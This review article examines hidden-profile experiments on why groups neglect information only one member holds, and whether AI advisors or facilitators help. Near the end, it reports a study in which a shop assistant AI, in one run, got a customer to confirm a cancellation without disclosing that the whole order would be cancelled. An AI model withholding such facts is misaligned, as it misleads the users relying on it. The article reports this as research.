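# Do AI advisors bring out the information that human groups leave unshared?

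## How groups overlook what only one member knows

Members of a group usually know different things before they make a decision together. On a hiring panel, for example, one person may have worked with a candidate and another may have read the references. Combining this knowledge is much of the reason for deciding as a group. Social psychologists have tested how well groups do this since the 1980s, and have mostly found that they do it badly. Members talk mainly about what everyone already knew, and a fact that only one person knows often goes unused, even when it would have changed the decision.

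More recently, researchers have begun to put AI systems into such discussions. Most of these are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can follow a conversation and reply in it. An AI advisor may have facts that nobody else in the group has, or it may have no information about the case and only guide the discussion. In either role, it could help the group use what only one member knows, make no difference, or lead the group to overlook information in a new way. Testing this requires a task in which the experimenter controls exactly who knows what, and the standard one is the hidden profile.

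### The task and its terms

A hidden profile is a decision task in which each member's own facts favour a wrong option and only the combined facts show the best one. The vocabulary for describing it goes back to *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which distinguishes two extreme cases. A *shared fact* is one that every member knows before the discussion begins, and an *unshared fact* is one that only a single member knows at that point. Stasser and Titus set aside the cases in between, where more than one member but not all of them know a fact. In ordinary English, to share a fact is to tell it to somebody, but here "shared" describes only who knew the fact at the start. An unshared fact therefore still counts as unshared after its owner tells the whole group.

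*Surfacing* a fact means mentioning it in the discussion so that the other members can take it into account. The group may then ignore the fact or *use* it, which means letting it change the decision.

In a hypothetical example, Ruth, Omar and Joan must choose between options A and B. A has six merits and B has four, all of equal weight. Each person knows all of B's merits but only two of A's, and each knows a different two.

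| | Merits of A known | Merits of B known | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | B |
| Omar | 2 (different ones) | 4 | B |
| Joan | 2 (different again) | 4 | B |
| All three combined | 6 | 4 | A |

Each member sees four merits in B and two in the other option, so each arrives preferring B. If the three vote immediately, they will choose B unanimously, and all of them will have reasoned correctly from what they know. B is the *favoured wrong option*, the one that looks best before members combine their facts. The view each member holds before the discussion is an *initial preference*.

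Pooling only a few of the unshared facts does not help the group much. Suppose each member mentions one of the two merits of A that only she or he knows. Everyone now knows four merits of A and four of B. If a fourth unshared fact comes out, at least one member still counts a tie. It takes five of the six to give every member more reasons for A than for B. Even if all six surface, the group may fail to use them and stay with B, perhaps because Omar doubts a merit that only Ruth can vouch for, or because Joan had already made up her mind.

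The task is hard because of how the facts are divided among the members, not because of the facts themselves. Stasser and Titus give a similar hypothetical case, with seven points in favour of A and four in favour of B. If three people each hold three of the points for A and two of the points for B, they all prefer A from the outset and would choose it without any discussion. The right choice depends on what they tell each other only when the points are divided so that their individual shares favour B. Stasser and Titus use "best" to mean the option that most of the group's combined facts support, which may not be the option that would turn out well.

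### Choosing a student president

Their experiment tested the idea on 228 students at Miami University in Ohio, who met in groups of four as a mock political caucus and picked a candidate for student body president. Each of the three candidates had a profile of sixteen items, covering grades, hobbies, and positions on dormitory visiting hours or local drinking rules. Other students had rated the items beforehand, so the experimenters knew which ones their participants would probably like. Candidate A had eight attractive items, four neutral and four unattractive. B and C each had four attractive, eight neutral and four unattractive.

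In 18 groups, every member read the full profiles. In another 21, each member's sheet gave only part of them. It listed two of A's eight attractive items and all four of his unattractive ones, but all four of B's attractive items and only one of his unattractive ones. Together, the four sheets contained the full profiles. In a third set of 18 groups, the sheets again left out most of A's attractive items, but two members' sheets favoured B and the other two favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected that open disagreement would make members share more of the facts.

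The experimenters told the students that their sheets might be incomplete and that other group members might know things they did not. The students read their sheets, stated a preference in private, handed the sheets back, wrote down what they could remember, and then met with their groups to talk.

| What members had read | Members preferring A before talking | Groups choosing A | Members preferring A after talking |
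|---|---|---|---|
| Full profiles | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Partial, tilted towards B | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| Partial, tilted towards B or C | 21% | 12% | 17% |

In the two partial conditions combined, 18% of 38 groups chose A (one group never reached a decision), compared with 83% of the fully informed groups. The first and last columns show that support for A rose after discussion among students who already had all the facts, but fell slightly among the others, who had the most to learn from one another.

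Seven groups with partial profiles chose A, but each had at least two members who preferred A before the discussion. In this experiment, discussion therefore never led a group with one supporter of A, or none, to the right answer. Disagreement did not help either. Groups split between B and C chose A somewhat less often than groups that leaned towards B, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

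The experiment cannot show whether members failed to mention the unshared facts or mentioned them and were ignored, because Stasser and Titus did not analyse the conversations. They asked members to write down what they remembered before and after the discussion, and compared the two lists. If members had pooled their information, they should have remembered more of the winner's faults afterwards, since most of those faults were unshared. Instead, the only reliable change in the partial conditions was that members remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which all four had read beforehand. Most likely, few of the unshared facts came up, but someone could also have mentioned a fault that the others ignored and then forgot before the test.

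### Doctors, cash prizes and notes

Later experimenters tracked the discussion itself. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave three-person teams of physicians two invented medical cases. Some of the case information went to all three physicians, and the rest was divided among them. The physicians were more likely to bring up the shared facts, and they brought them up earlier. One obvious doubt about the caucus study is that undergraduates choosing an imaginary president have no professional habit of putting evidence together. Physicians do have that habit, and they still favored shared information.

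The 1985 result may also reflect the students' motives. They gained nothing by choosing A, and they may have wanted different things from a president, since a third of those who read the full profiles preferred another candidate. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, removed both problems by replacing the descriptions with bare ratings and paying for results. Each positive rating on the chosen candidate earned a dollar, and each negative one cost fifty cents. Initial preferences became more uniform, but the decisions did not improve. Working from memory, as in the original study, 2 of 18 groups found the best of the three candidates, which is worse than choosing at random.

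Then the same students did it again with their sheets in front of them, and 12 of 12 groups found the best candidate.

Lightle and colleagues attribute much of the phenomenon to errors of recall, but their experiment is limited evidence that poor memory explains all of it. Only 24 students took part, in reshuffled groups, and the rounds with sheets always came last. More importantly, every fact was a plus or a minus with a known value, so a group that had the facts on paper only needed to add them up, and nobody had to be persuaded that a fact counted against an option. The 12 successes therefore show that groups can use unshared facts when the facts are easy to bring up and their weight is beyond dispute. Most real decisions don't meet the second condition.

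Lightle and colleagues also ran a version with far less to remember, using seven characteristics for each candidate instead of sixteen. Individual members now recalled about 85% of what they had read. Groups chose the best candidate 35% of the time, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Discussion still helped, because only about 5% of members had preferred that candidate beforehand.

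Some groups do much better. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, asked groups of three to six people to fill a university post from three candidates, and 23 of the 44 groups they analysed agreed on the right one. Participants could make notes for the discussion, and knew that exactly one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute should count equally. The study did not vary these conditions, so we can only guess that they explain the success, but both would make the task more like the version with sheets in hand. By contrast, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found that groups still made poor choices in an online version with 281 groups of five. The failure is therefore common, but its size depends a good deal on the set-up, which is a reason to look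 at many studies at once.

### What the studies add up to

Three meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of many separate experiments, give the best overall view. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) covered 65 hidden-profile studies from a period of 25 years. Their headline figure is that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information. (In the caucus experiment the two success rates differed by a factor of about four and a half.)

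Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, drew on a broader sample of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, including working teams as well as laboratory ones. They found a correlation of .69 between whether a fact was shared and how much time the group spent discussing it. A correlation of zero would mean that groups gave shared and unshared facts equal time. They convert the .69 correlation into a gap of 1.38 standard deviations, which is large by the conventions of psychology. The correlation was higher, at .86, in tasks where nobody can demonstrate that an answer is right, although that figure is based on only four studies.

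Across the studies, teams that shared more information also tended to perform better, with a correlation of .42. The correlation was .50 for sharing facts that other members lacked and .32 for general openness, meaning how broadly and freely a team communicates, whatever the facts in question. When studies measured performance by objective results such as profits or simulation scores, the overall correlation dropped to .21.

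The researchers found that teams shared more information when their members were similar and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. Teams whose members differed and depended on one another's knowledge shared less, even though they had the most to gain from pooling what they knew.

Reimer and colleagues (2010) analysed 45 independent effects from 20 publications in which experimenters had controlled which facts were shared. Groups discussed more shared than unshared facts, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected. It shrank when groups had few options and when they had less than half an hour to talk. It also tended to be smaller in hidden-profile tasks than in tasks where the options were equally attractive.

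That last result is compatible with groups doing worst on hidden profiles, because lopsided talk is not the only problem. A conversation's balance between shared and unshared facts is different from its coverage, meaning how many of the unshared facts come up at all. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Joan mention all six of A's hidden merits but spend most of the hour repeating B's merits. Their talk is heavily tilted towards shared facts, yet they have everything they need to choose A. Now suppose two of them each mention one unshared merit of A, and no other facts come up. They have discussed only unshared facts, but the member who stayed silent counts four merits on each side, and the other two still count three for A and four for B.

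Lu, Yuan and McLeod measured how fully group members pooled their unshared facts (coverage) and how much they concentrated the discussion on those facts (focus). According to Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, decision quality correlated .56 with coverage and only .25 with focus. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) had reported the same pattern in a single experiment, in which three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, as usual, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

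A good way to judge an AI advisor, or any other remedy, is to count how many of the available unshared facts came out. The share of the conversation spent on those facts is a weak sign of improvement. The decision needs a separate check, because a correlation of .56 still leaves many groups that heard the facts and chose wrongly.

The hidden profile is also a simplified model of a meeting. Its participants are usually strangers, and whether members know each other can affect how well a group does. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that all-stranger groups were the most likely to identify the suspect in a crime when everyone had the same evidence, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when some of the clues were unshared. The experimenter also sets one right answer and lists all the relevant facts in advance, so members don't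 have to work out, as they would in an ordinary meeting, which of the many things they know are worth saying.

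## Why unshared facts go unmentioned or unused

Psychologists and economists have proposed six main explanations for why groups fail at hidden profiles, and each implies a different remedy. For example, a longer meeting should help if members run out of time before they have said what they know, but not if they have heard every fact and still prefer their first choice.

### More people can mention a shared fact

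The simplest explanation, which Stasser and Titus put forward in the 1980s, requires no bias in anyone's thinking. A fact surfaces if at least one of the people who know it mentions it, and more people are in a position to mention a shared fact. Suppose n members know a fact and each mentions it with probability p, whatever the others do. The probability that they all stay silent is (1 - p)^n, so the probability that the fact surfaces is

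1 - (1 - p)^n

In the earlier example, Ruth, Omar and Joan all know B's four merits, but each of A's six merits is known to only one of them. If p is 0.4, a merit of B comes up with probability 1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784, and a merit of A with probability 0.4. On average, the discussion will include 4 × 0.784 = 3.14 merits of B and 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 merits of A. B sounds better, even though all three members are equally willing to mention everything they know.

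For A to lead on average, 6p must be larger than 4 × [1 - (1 - p)^3], which happens only when p exceeds about 0.63. The real difficulty is greater, because the three members still remember B's merits when nobody mentions them. As before, all three come to favour A only if at least five of its six merits are mentioned. The last column of the table gives the chance of that.

| p | Merits of B mentioned, on average | Merits of A mentioned, on average | Chance that at least five merits of A surface |
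|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.95 | 1.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 3.14 | 2.4 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 3.74 | 3.6 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 3.97 | 4.8 | 66% |

The calculation assumes that members mention facts independently, that every fact is equally likely to come to mind, and that all the merits weigh the same. The first two assumptions don't hold in real conversations, because one remark prompts another and people tend to say what seems important to them.

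*Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007), a review of this research, describes a later version of the model, by Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys, that follows a discussion over time. Each of the three people in the example knows four merits of B and two of A. If the first speaker picks one at random, it will be a merit of B two times out of three. But B has only four merits, and once those have been mentioned, anything new must be a merit of A. Unshared facts should therefore tend to come up late, as they did among the physicians diagnosing invented cases, and a group that stops early will mostly miss unshared facts.

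Groups also repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones after both have come up. Sampling doesn't explain this, because by then everyone has heard both.

### Members trade preferences and stop when they agree

Groups often stop discussing early because their members agree. On this view, people use a meeting to compare preferences and settle on the most popular option. In a hidden profile, nearly everyone arrives preferring the wrong option, so hardly anyone speaks for the best one.

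In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) had groups of three read short descriptions of students and judge the students, first individually and then together. They hypothesized that a fact's influence on the group's judgment depends on how many members knew it beforehand. Combining members' opinions would produce this pattern even if nobody mentioned any facts, because a fact that all three members know has already shaped three opinions, while an unshared fact has shaped only one. Gigone and Hastie later concluded that members exchanged and combined their opinions but "paid little attention to anything else".

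Their procedure may have encouraged this. According to Brodbeck and colleagues, the groups made 36 decisions in 56 minutes on average, or about one every minute and a half, which leaves little time to go through the evidence. By contrast, about a third of the juries studied by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington began with the evidence and built a story from it before choosing a verdict. Another third voted early and often, and the rest had no clear style.

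Disagreement should help if early agreement is the problem, but the evidence is mixed. In the caucus experiment, groups split between two wrong candidates did no better than the others. In the first of two later experiments that Brodbeck and colleagues describe, groups whose members disagreed at the outset talked for longer and learned more new facts. In the second, such groups also made better decisions, even when none of their members had started out preferring the right option. The disagreement apparently has to be real, since asking someone to play devil's advocate hasn't had the same benefit.

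### People judge new facts by their first choice

Group members may still choose wrongly even if every fact surfaces and nobody pushes for agreement. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested this with participants working alone. They read part of the information about some job candidates, then the transcript of an invented discussion that included every fact but reached no decision. Most of those whose initial information was misleading still missed the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their initial preference more highly than facts that contradicted it, which helped to explain why they kept their first choice.

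People have no obvious reason to question a new fact that fits what they already believe. When a fact conflicts with a belief, they examine it more closely and find more flaws in it, because the conflict suggests that one of the two is wrong. They can do this without trying to protect their pride.

The transcript still had some features of a group discussion, such as the invented members confirming the facts they had in common. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) replaced the transcript with three plain one-page lists in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*. They divided the facts about three candidates for a professorship among the lists so that each list favoured the same wrong candidate, and they varied how people received the lists.

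| What participants did | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Alone: read one list, stated a preference, then read the other two | 25% |
| Alone: read all three lists before choosing | 78% |
| Alone: read every fact once, on a single list | 87% |
| In threes: read one list each, stated a preference, then talked | 7% |
| In threes: read every fact, stated a preference, then talked | 100% |

The people in the first two rows ended up with the same three lists, and the main difference was whether they had chosen a candidate before seeing all of them. (There was a smaller difference in labelling. The first group's initial list was called "your information", and people tend to trust their own information more than other people's.)

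Faulmüller and colleagues then estimated how much of the groups' failure this effect could explain on its own. They considered groups of three in which every fact surfaces, but each member has only a 25% chance of recognising the best candidate. If the majority decides, at least two members must recognise that candidate, which happens in about 16% of groups. If one member who recognises the candidate can always convince the others, the figure rises to 1 - 0.75^3, or 58%. This is the sampling formula again, with the chance of recognising the answer in place of the chance of mentioning a fact. Only 7% of the real groups chose the best candidate, which is not reliably different from 16% in a sample of this size.

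On this estimate, at least two in five groups would still choose the wrong candidate even if every fact came out. The estimate is rough because the 25% comes from four people out of sixteen. That result is compatible with true rates from about 7% to 52%, which would put the more optimistic figure between 20% and 89%. The difference between 25% and 78% is more certain.

Real groups may also strengthen the bias. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that being in the majority made people more biased in favour of their own preference when they judged unshared facts, but not when they judged shared ones (*Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*).

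### Nobody else can confirm an unshared fact

If Joan mentions a merit of B, Ruth and Omar can confirm it because they read it too, but they have to take her word for the merits of A that only she knows. Treating a fact as more credible because another member can confirm it is called social validation, and in a hidden profile it favours the wrong option.

The tendency to value facts that others can confirm is easy to confuse with ownership, the tendency to trust what one already knew over what one hears from somebody else. A shared fact benefits from both, since each member already knew it and the others can confirm it. Brodbeck and colleagues report that Mojzisch and colleagues separated the two effects. People thought better of facts that another member could corroborate, whether they had known those facts beforehand or first heard them in the discussion.

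The effect of a fact being shared is also easy to confuse with the effect of a member's first choice, because shared facts usually support the option that members already prefer. *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2003) found that each has its own effect on how people treat a fact. In another experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues made the two conflict for some participants. All participants read a transcript in which the facts that other members confirmed favoured candidate B, although A was the best candidate. Before that, some had read facts that made them prefer B, and others had read facts that made them prefer C.

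In both conditions, 58% kept their first choice. Among those who had started with C, only 19% moved to B, the candidate the confirmed facts supported. Confirmation from other members therefore had little effect on whether people changed their minds. But the test was on paper, and the two imaginary colleagues said in neutral terms that they had the same information. Real colleagues who nod at some remarks and frown at others might have more influence.

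Relying on social validation is partly sensible, because people in ordinary meetings do misremember things. In these experiments, though, every fact is true, so doubting one can only do harm.

### Members misremember facts that nobody can correct

Experiments by Lightle and colleagues, in which paid students chose candidates using only ratings, show how poor memory affects a group. The researchers compared their groups with a hypothetical ideal group whose four members each recall any given fact with the same probability p, never make mistakes, mention everything they recall, and pick the candidate with the highest total. A shared fact comes up with probability 1 - (1 - p)^4, as in the sampling model, except that here members fail to mention a fact because they forget it, not because they stay silent about it.

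With sixteen characteristics for each candidate, students had to recall more than 58% of what they had read for the best candidate to come out ahead on average. They recalled 33%, so even the ideal group would usually have failed. With seven characteristics, students recalled 85%, and the ideal group would have succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 35% for the real groups.

Some students had much worse memories than others, but allowing for this lowered the predicted success rate only to 77%. Students were also worse at remembering the faults of the candidate they preferred, but without this bias the actual success rate would have risen from 35% to 40.5% at most. Neither factor comes close to explaining the gap between the predicted and actual rates.

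Outright errors made the difference. Students got 12.7% of the ratings wrong, for instance by remembering a minus as a plus. When someone misremembered a shared rating, the others could correct it, and did so in 124 of 141 cases, but nobody could correct an unshared rating. Because the shared ratings favoured the wrong candidate and the unshared ones favoured the best, these corrections helped the wrong candidate. Lightle and colleagues calculate that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time if they had been able to correct the unshared ratings equally often. Checking for errors may also be one reason groups spend so long on what everyone knows, since two people's memories can conflict only about facts they have both seen.

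It is less clear how far this applies to other tasks. A column of pluses and minuses is easy to mix up, whereas someone who reads that a candidate once failed a course may forget it but is unlikely to remember the opposite. In reply, Lightle and colleagues estimate an even higher error rate, 30%, for the original caucus experiment, but they assume that every student who preferred the best candidate after reading a misleading sheet did so by mistake. This assumption is extreme, as they acknowledge, because some of those students may have had different tastes.

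The groups usually used the facts they wrote down, choosing a candidate with the highest total on their own checklist in 93% of cases. This does not contradict Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, because the facts had fixed cash values and the groups could not dismiss an inconvenient one. Each set of experiments removes one obstacle, either facts going unmentioned or facts being dismissed, and groups or individuals still fail because of the other.

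### Members keep facts to themselves

All the explanations so far assume that members want the group to succeed. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero argued in 2004 that researchers had taken this for granted. People in meetings also want to look competent, win the argument or get promoted, and may hold back facts that weaken their case.

Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, tested the idea with 30 groups of three psychology students, who had to work out who had caused a road accident. All three members had the same 19 clues, and each had three more that the others lacked. Each member's initial clues pointed to a different innocent suspect. Members kept their clue sheets during the discussion and knew which clues only they held, so forgetting could not explain why they left clues unmentioned. Half of the groups had to find the best solution together, while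 in the other half each member had to try to be the first to offer it.

In cooperative groups, 65% of the clues that members mentioned were unshared, compared with 38% in competitive groups. Every member named the right person in 93% of the cooperative groups and 33% of the competitive ones. A second experiment, with students from various subjects, gave similar results (85% and 22%). Competing members trusted each other less, and this mistrust statistically accounted for the drop in unshared clues mentioned.

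Discussion time may explain part of the difference, because members of the competitive groups were also racing to answer. Any member could end the discussion by announcing an answer, and these groups talked for 131 seconds on average, against 216 in the cooperative groups. Toma and Butera point out that someone in the cooperative groups also first proposed the final answer after about 131 seconds, but those groups then had nearly a minute and a half more to mention clues and persuade the other members.

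They also tried to find out whether competition led to worse decisions because members said less or because they used less of what was said. To measure use, they counted the times a member ruled out a suspect whom someone had initially preferred. Cooperative groups did this 4.2 times on average and competitive groups 1.6 times. When the analysis included both measures, ruling out suspects predicted success, but the number of unshared clues mentioned did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the two measures overlap. In their example of ruling someone out, a member says it can't be Mrs. Y because the guilty person is a man, which also reveals an unshared clue. Thirty groups are too few to separate the two measures with much confidence.

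The experiment also casts doubt on the sampling model's assumption that every fact is equally likely to come up. Across all groups, members mentioned 6.8 of the 9 unshared clues but only 8.2 of the 19 shared ones, the opposite of the usual pattern. They knew which clues the others lacked, and they may also have brought up the unshared ones because those seemed more important, as they had to people in a pilot study.

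Competition can also affect how people judge what they hear. In *Strategic use of preference confirmation in group decision making*, Toma, Gilles and Butera gave 80 students the same case to solve alone, using facts from two imaginary partners. When the partners were rivals who preferred other suspects, 14 of 20 students kept their first choice, compared with 4 of 20 when the partners were collaborators who disagreed in the same way. People can therefore stick with a first choice partly to avoid giving in to a competitor.

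### How the explanations fit together

Brodbeck and colleagues combine several of these explanations in what they call the information asymmetries model. An asymmetry here is an imbalance, and the first one is in how the facts are divided: only in a hidden profile can a group make a better decision than a simple vote. To gain from that situation, the group has to avoid three imbalances in how it handles information:

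- a negotiation focus, where members trade preferences instead of facts;
- a discussion bias, where they mention and repeat shared facts, and facts that support their initial preferences, more than others;
- an evaluation bias, where they also give those same kinds of facts more credit.

According to the model, each imbalance makes it harder for members to learn from one another, but it should lead to worse decisions only in a hidden profile. When every member's own facts already favour the best option, a group can briefly exchange preferences and still choose correctly. This may help explain why groups learn so little from experience. The same habits work well enough in other meetings, and groups seldom find out which meetings involved a hidden profile.

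The imbalances also make each other worse. Trading preferences ends the discussion early, when shared facts still dominate it. Members who think little of a fact are less likely to mention it, so one person's biased judgment also skews what the whole group hears. Brodbeck and colleagues conclude that a remedy aimed at one imbalance will often fail because the others remain, and report that successful remedies have tended to address several at once. However, they drew this pattern from existing studies, and they acknowledge that some of the links between the imbalances were untested.

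In the model, deliberate withholding is one possible cause of the discussion bias, alongside more innocent ones. The model does not include the uncorrectable errors that Lightle and colleagues described two years later. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to teams that include an AI.

### Surfacing or use

Sampling and faulty recall explain why facts go unmentioned. A misremembered fact also counts as unmentioned, because the group hears something else. Biased evaluation and social validation mainly explain why groups fail to use facts that have been mentioned, although members may also keep quiet about a fact they don't think much of. Negotiation keeps facts from being mentioned by cutting the discussion short, and keeps them from being used by letting opinions decide the outcome. Withholding is by definition a failure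 to mention facts, but the rivalry behind it can also make people resist the facts they hear.

| Explanation | Mainly concerns | What should help if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Surfacing | More time, or asking each member in turn |
| Negotiation | Both | Discussing the facts before anyone states a preference |
| Biased evaluation | Use | Seeing all the facts before forming a preference |
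| Social validation | Use | A way to check a fact, or knowing that its owner is an expert |
| Faulty recall | Surfacing | Written notes, or a second person who knows each fact |
| Deliberate withholding | Surfacing | Rewarding the group's result instead of the individual's |

Experimenters who only count the facts mentioned can't test explanations of why mentioned facts go unused. They need a design like Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's, which ensures that every fact comes up, so a wrong choice can't be due to unmentioned facts.

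## Three views of what an AI advisor changes

The six explanations are all about people, who forget things, take sides, and worry about how they look. An AI in the same discussion may not have these weaknesses, and researchers disagree about how to use that. Some expect the AI to supply the facts that the group is missing. Others want it to draw those facts out of people, which it can try to do without knowing anything about the case. Still others are more pessimistic and expect most of what the AI knows to go unused because of how people and chatbots talk to each other.

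### What the advisor knows

An AI advisor's effect depends largely on which facts it has. A *fully informed advisor* has all the facts that the human members hold between them. A *partly informed advisor* has some facts that no human member has and lacks some that the members do have. A *facilitator*, which can be an AI or a person, has none of the facts of the case and only steers the discussion.

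An AI could join Ruth, Omar and Joan in any of these roles.

| Advisor | In the example | What a better decision would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | Joins the three people and has all ten merits | The group pooled what its members already knew |
| Partly informed | Takes Joan's place, with B's four merits and the two of A's that only she knew | The group used facts that only the AI had |
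| Facilitator | Joins the three people and has none of the merits | People told each other more, or weighed it better |

Zercher and colleagues tested both kinds of informed advisor. Students chose a pilot for an airline with the help of a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Some teams had three students and a version of Alex that had all the facts. In other teams, Alex took the place of the third student and received that student's facts, so the hidden profile stayed the same.

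In experiments, a fully informed AI advisor usually knows only facts that at least one human also knows, and Zercher and colleagues describe its contribution as a summary of the knowledge spread across the team. Once it joins, the group has, strictly speaking, no unshared facts, because one person and the AI both know each of A's merits. The AI can mention a fact when the person who knows it stays silent, correct it when that person misremembers it, and confirm it when the others doubt it. If the team then chooses well, pooling the facts has worked, but we still don't know whether an AI would bring up something that only it knew, or whether people would believe it.

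Somebody also has to collect the facts. In the laboratory, the experimenter writes them into the AI's instructions. In an office, unless the AI can read everyone's files, someone would first have to get them from Ruth, Omar and Joan, and groups tend to fail at that step. Anyone who had the complete list could hand it round without an AI, since most people in the professorship experiment chose well when they read every fact on one list.

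### The AI supplies the missing facts

The case for using the AI as a source starts from its lack of human motives for withholding information, such as winning a promotion or protecting one's standing in the group. Zercher and colleagues argue that AI team members, unlike humans, don't tend to withhold unshared information and aren't affected by the discussion biases of the people around them.

The next advantage is memory. The students in the pilot experiment had ten minutes to memorise their candidates and then had to talk without any other tools. The program put Alex's facts in the model's context, so the model didn't have to memorise them. This is a real advantage, but written notes would give students the same one.

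An AI can also present all the facts at once. People bring up facts one at a time and often stop when they agree. The pilot task had forty facts, which a language model can list in a single message before anyone settles on a candidate.

Zercher and colleagues add that a fully informed AI will recommend the best option, which in a hidden profile is the one that people like least. The surprise should give them a reason to stop exchanging preferences and return to the evidence. A partly informed AI, however, has the same misleading selection of facts as everyone else, so it will probably recommend a wrong option too, and its agreement could make people more confident in their mistake. Zercher and colleagues therefore predicted a smaller benefit from the partly informed Alex.

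Finally, facts from an AI might encourage people to contribute their own. Yan and Gurkan (2023), in *It Depends on the Timing*, had a chatbot give teams critical information in either the first or the second half of a product development task. Teams that got it early made better decisions, and Yan and Gurkan suggest that the chatbot set off a "ripple effect" of sharing among the members. Gurkan and Yan, in *Chatbot Catalysts*, also report that teams helped early discussed more varied information. Both studies compared early help with late help, so they don't show how the teams would have done without a chatbot. The experimenters also set the chatbot's timing, so it didn't have to recognise the right moment itself.

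### The AI draws facts out of people

A hidden profile is a task in which the group's members already hold all the information they need between them. The facilitator's supporters conclude that the AI should help with the discussion and leave the members to supply the facts. Alsobay and colleagues distinguish two kinds of help a facilitator can give. *Process interventions* organise the discussion, for instance by keeping time, calling on quiet members or summing up. *Content interventions* add information or opinions about the decision itself, and only these require knowledge of the case.

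In 1993, Phillips and Phillips wrote that a computer could not do a facilitator's essential work of observing, attending and intervening. Alsobay and colleagues think this has changed. A language model can follow a fast group chat and keep track of who has and hasn't spoken, which is tiring for a person. It also costs much less than the facilitators listed in one American directory, who typically charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day in early 2025.

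Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 2026) match each process intervention to a specific group problem. If members are losing track of details, the AI summarises. If someone has gone quiet, it nudges that person to contribute. If everyone agrees too quickly, it plays devil's advocate and proposes another option. Playing devil's advocate is the least promising of the three, given the poor record of humans in that role.

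Córdova and colleagues also give a reason for not showing the AI the facts. Groups may rely too heavily on an assistant that offers answers, lose interest in the decision, or agree so easily that they lose the variety of views that made them worth consulting. A facilitator that has never seen the facts can't give people a conclusion drawn from them, although it could still bias the discussion by leaving something out of a summary. A group can also use it without giving it confidential information.

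The main weakness of this approach is that an AI that hears only the conversation can't detect information that people haven't shared. It may detect that Joan has been quiet, but not that she alone knows two of A's merits, and she may not realise this herself. Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, point out that people tend to assume that others already know what they know. They propose an AI that works out what each member alone knows and encourages that person to share it.

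Their program is a step in this direction. Teams had to identify an art thief from five possible answers. Each copy of the program reads the messages that one team member sends and receives. It estimates how likely that member thinks each answer is, and keeps a separate estimate for each teammate in contact with them. The estimates for teammates start with all five answers equally likely and change as messages come in. For example, "it might be #4" raises the sender's estimated belief in answer 4. When the estimates for the member and a teammate differ sharply, the member probably knows something the teammate doesn't, and a prompt to share it could help.

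The program does more than a facilitator could, because each copy starts with its own person's clues. It tracks opinions about the thief rather than individual facts. Westby and Riedl coded the messages by hand and tested the prompts only in simulations based on recorded chats, so we don't know how people would respond to the prompts.

### Conversation leaves the AI's knowledge unused

The pessimistic case draws on several lines of work, most of them about one person using an assistant rather than about groups. It starts from the claim that chatbots mainly answer questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) traces this to training. Developers typically reward a model for its next reply alone, which does little to encourage replies that only help later in the conversation. Even Alex, whose purpose was to bring facts to the team, fits this pattern. It opened with a greeting and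 an offer of help, and Zercher and colleagues tested that it was working properly by checking whether it provided its full information "if asked".

However, people don't always know what to ask. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026), a position paper about AI systems that take the initiative, criticizes most current systems for assuming that users can say in advance what information they need. Suppose A is a job candidate. Ruth can ask the AI about references she hasn't read, but only if she knows they exist. Kaur and colleagues use the term "unknown unknowns" for gaps that people aren't aware of. Every unshared fact in a hidden profile is an unknown unknown for the people who lack it.

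This premise is weaker in the laboratory than it sounds. Ruth doesn't need to know what she is missing to type "tell me everything you know about both candidates". Zercher and colleagues also told their participants that Alex had information relevant to the decision. One broad question is enough when the AI has a few dozen facts, but it is much less useful when the AI can search ten thousand documents and has to choose what to mention.

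To choose well, the AI has to judge what other people don't know. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, study this as *information disclosure*, which means telling users things they probably don't know but need for their next decision. More thinking doesn't help users if the AI doesn't share the result. In one example, a customer of a simulated online shop wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order, but the shop can cancel only whole orders. In one run, the AI explained this and the customer decided to keep the order. In another, the AI first reasoned in private, then asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rule, and the customer agreed.

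An AI advisor could also find out what people know by asking them questions, but AI agents don't always ask about the right things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for a user, more than half of the agents' questions were about requirements the user had already stated.

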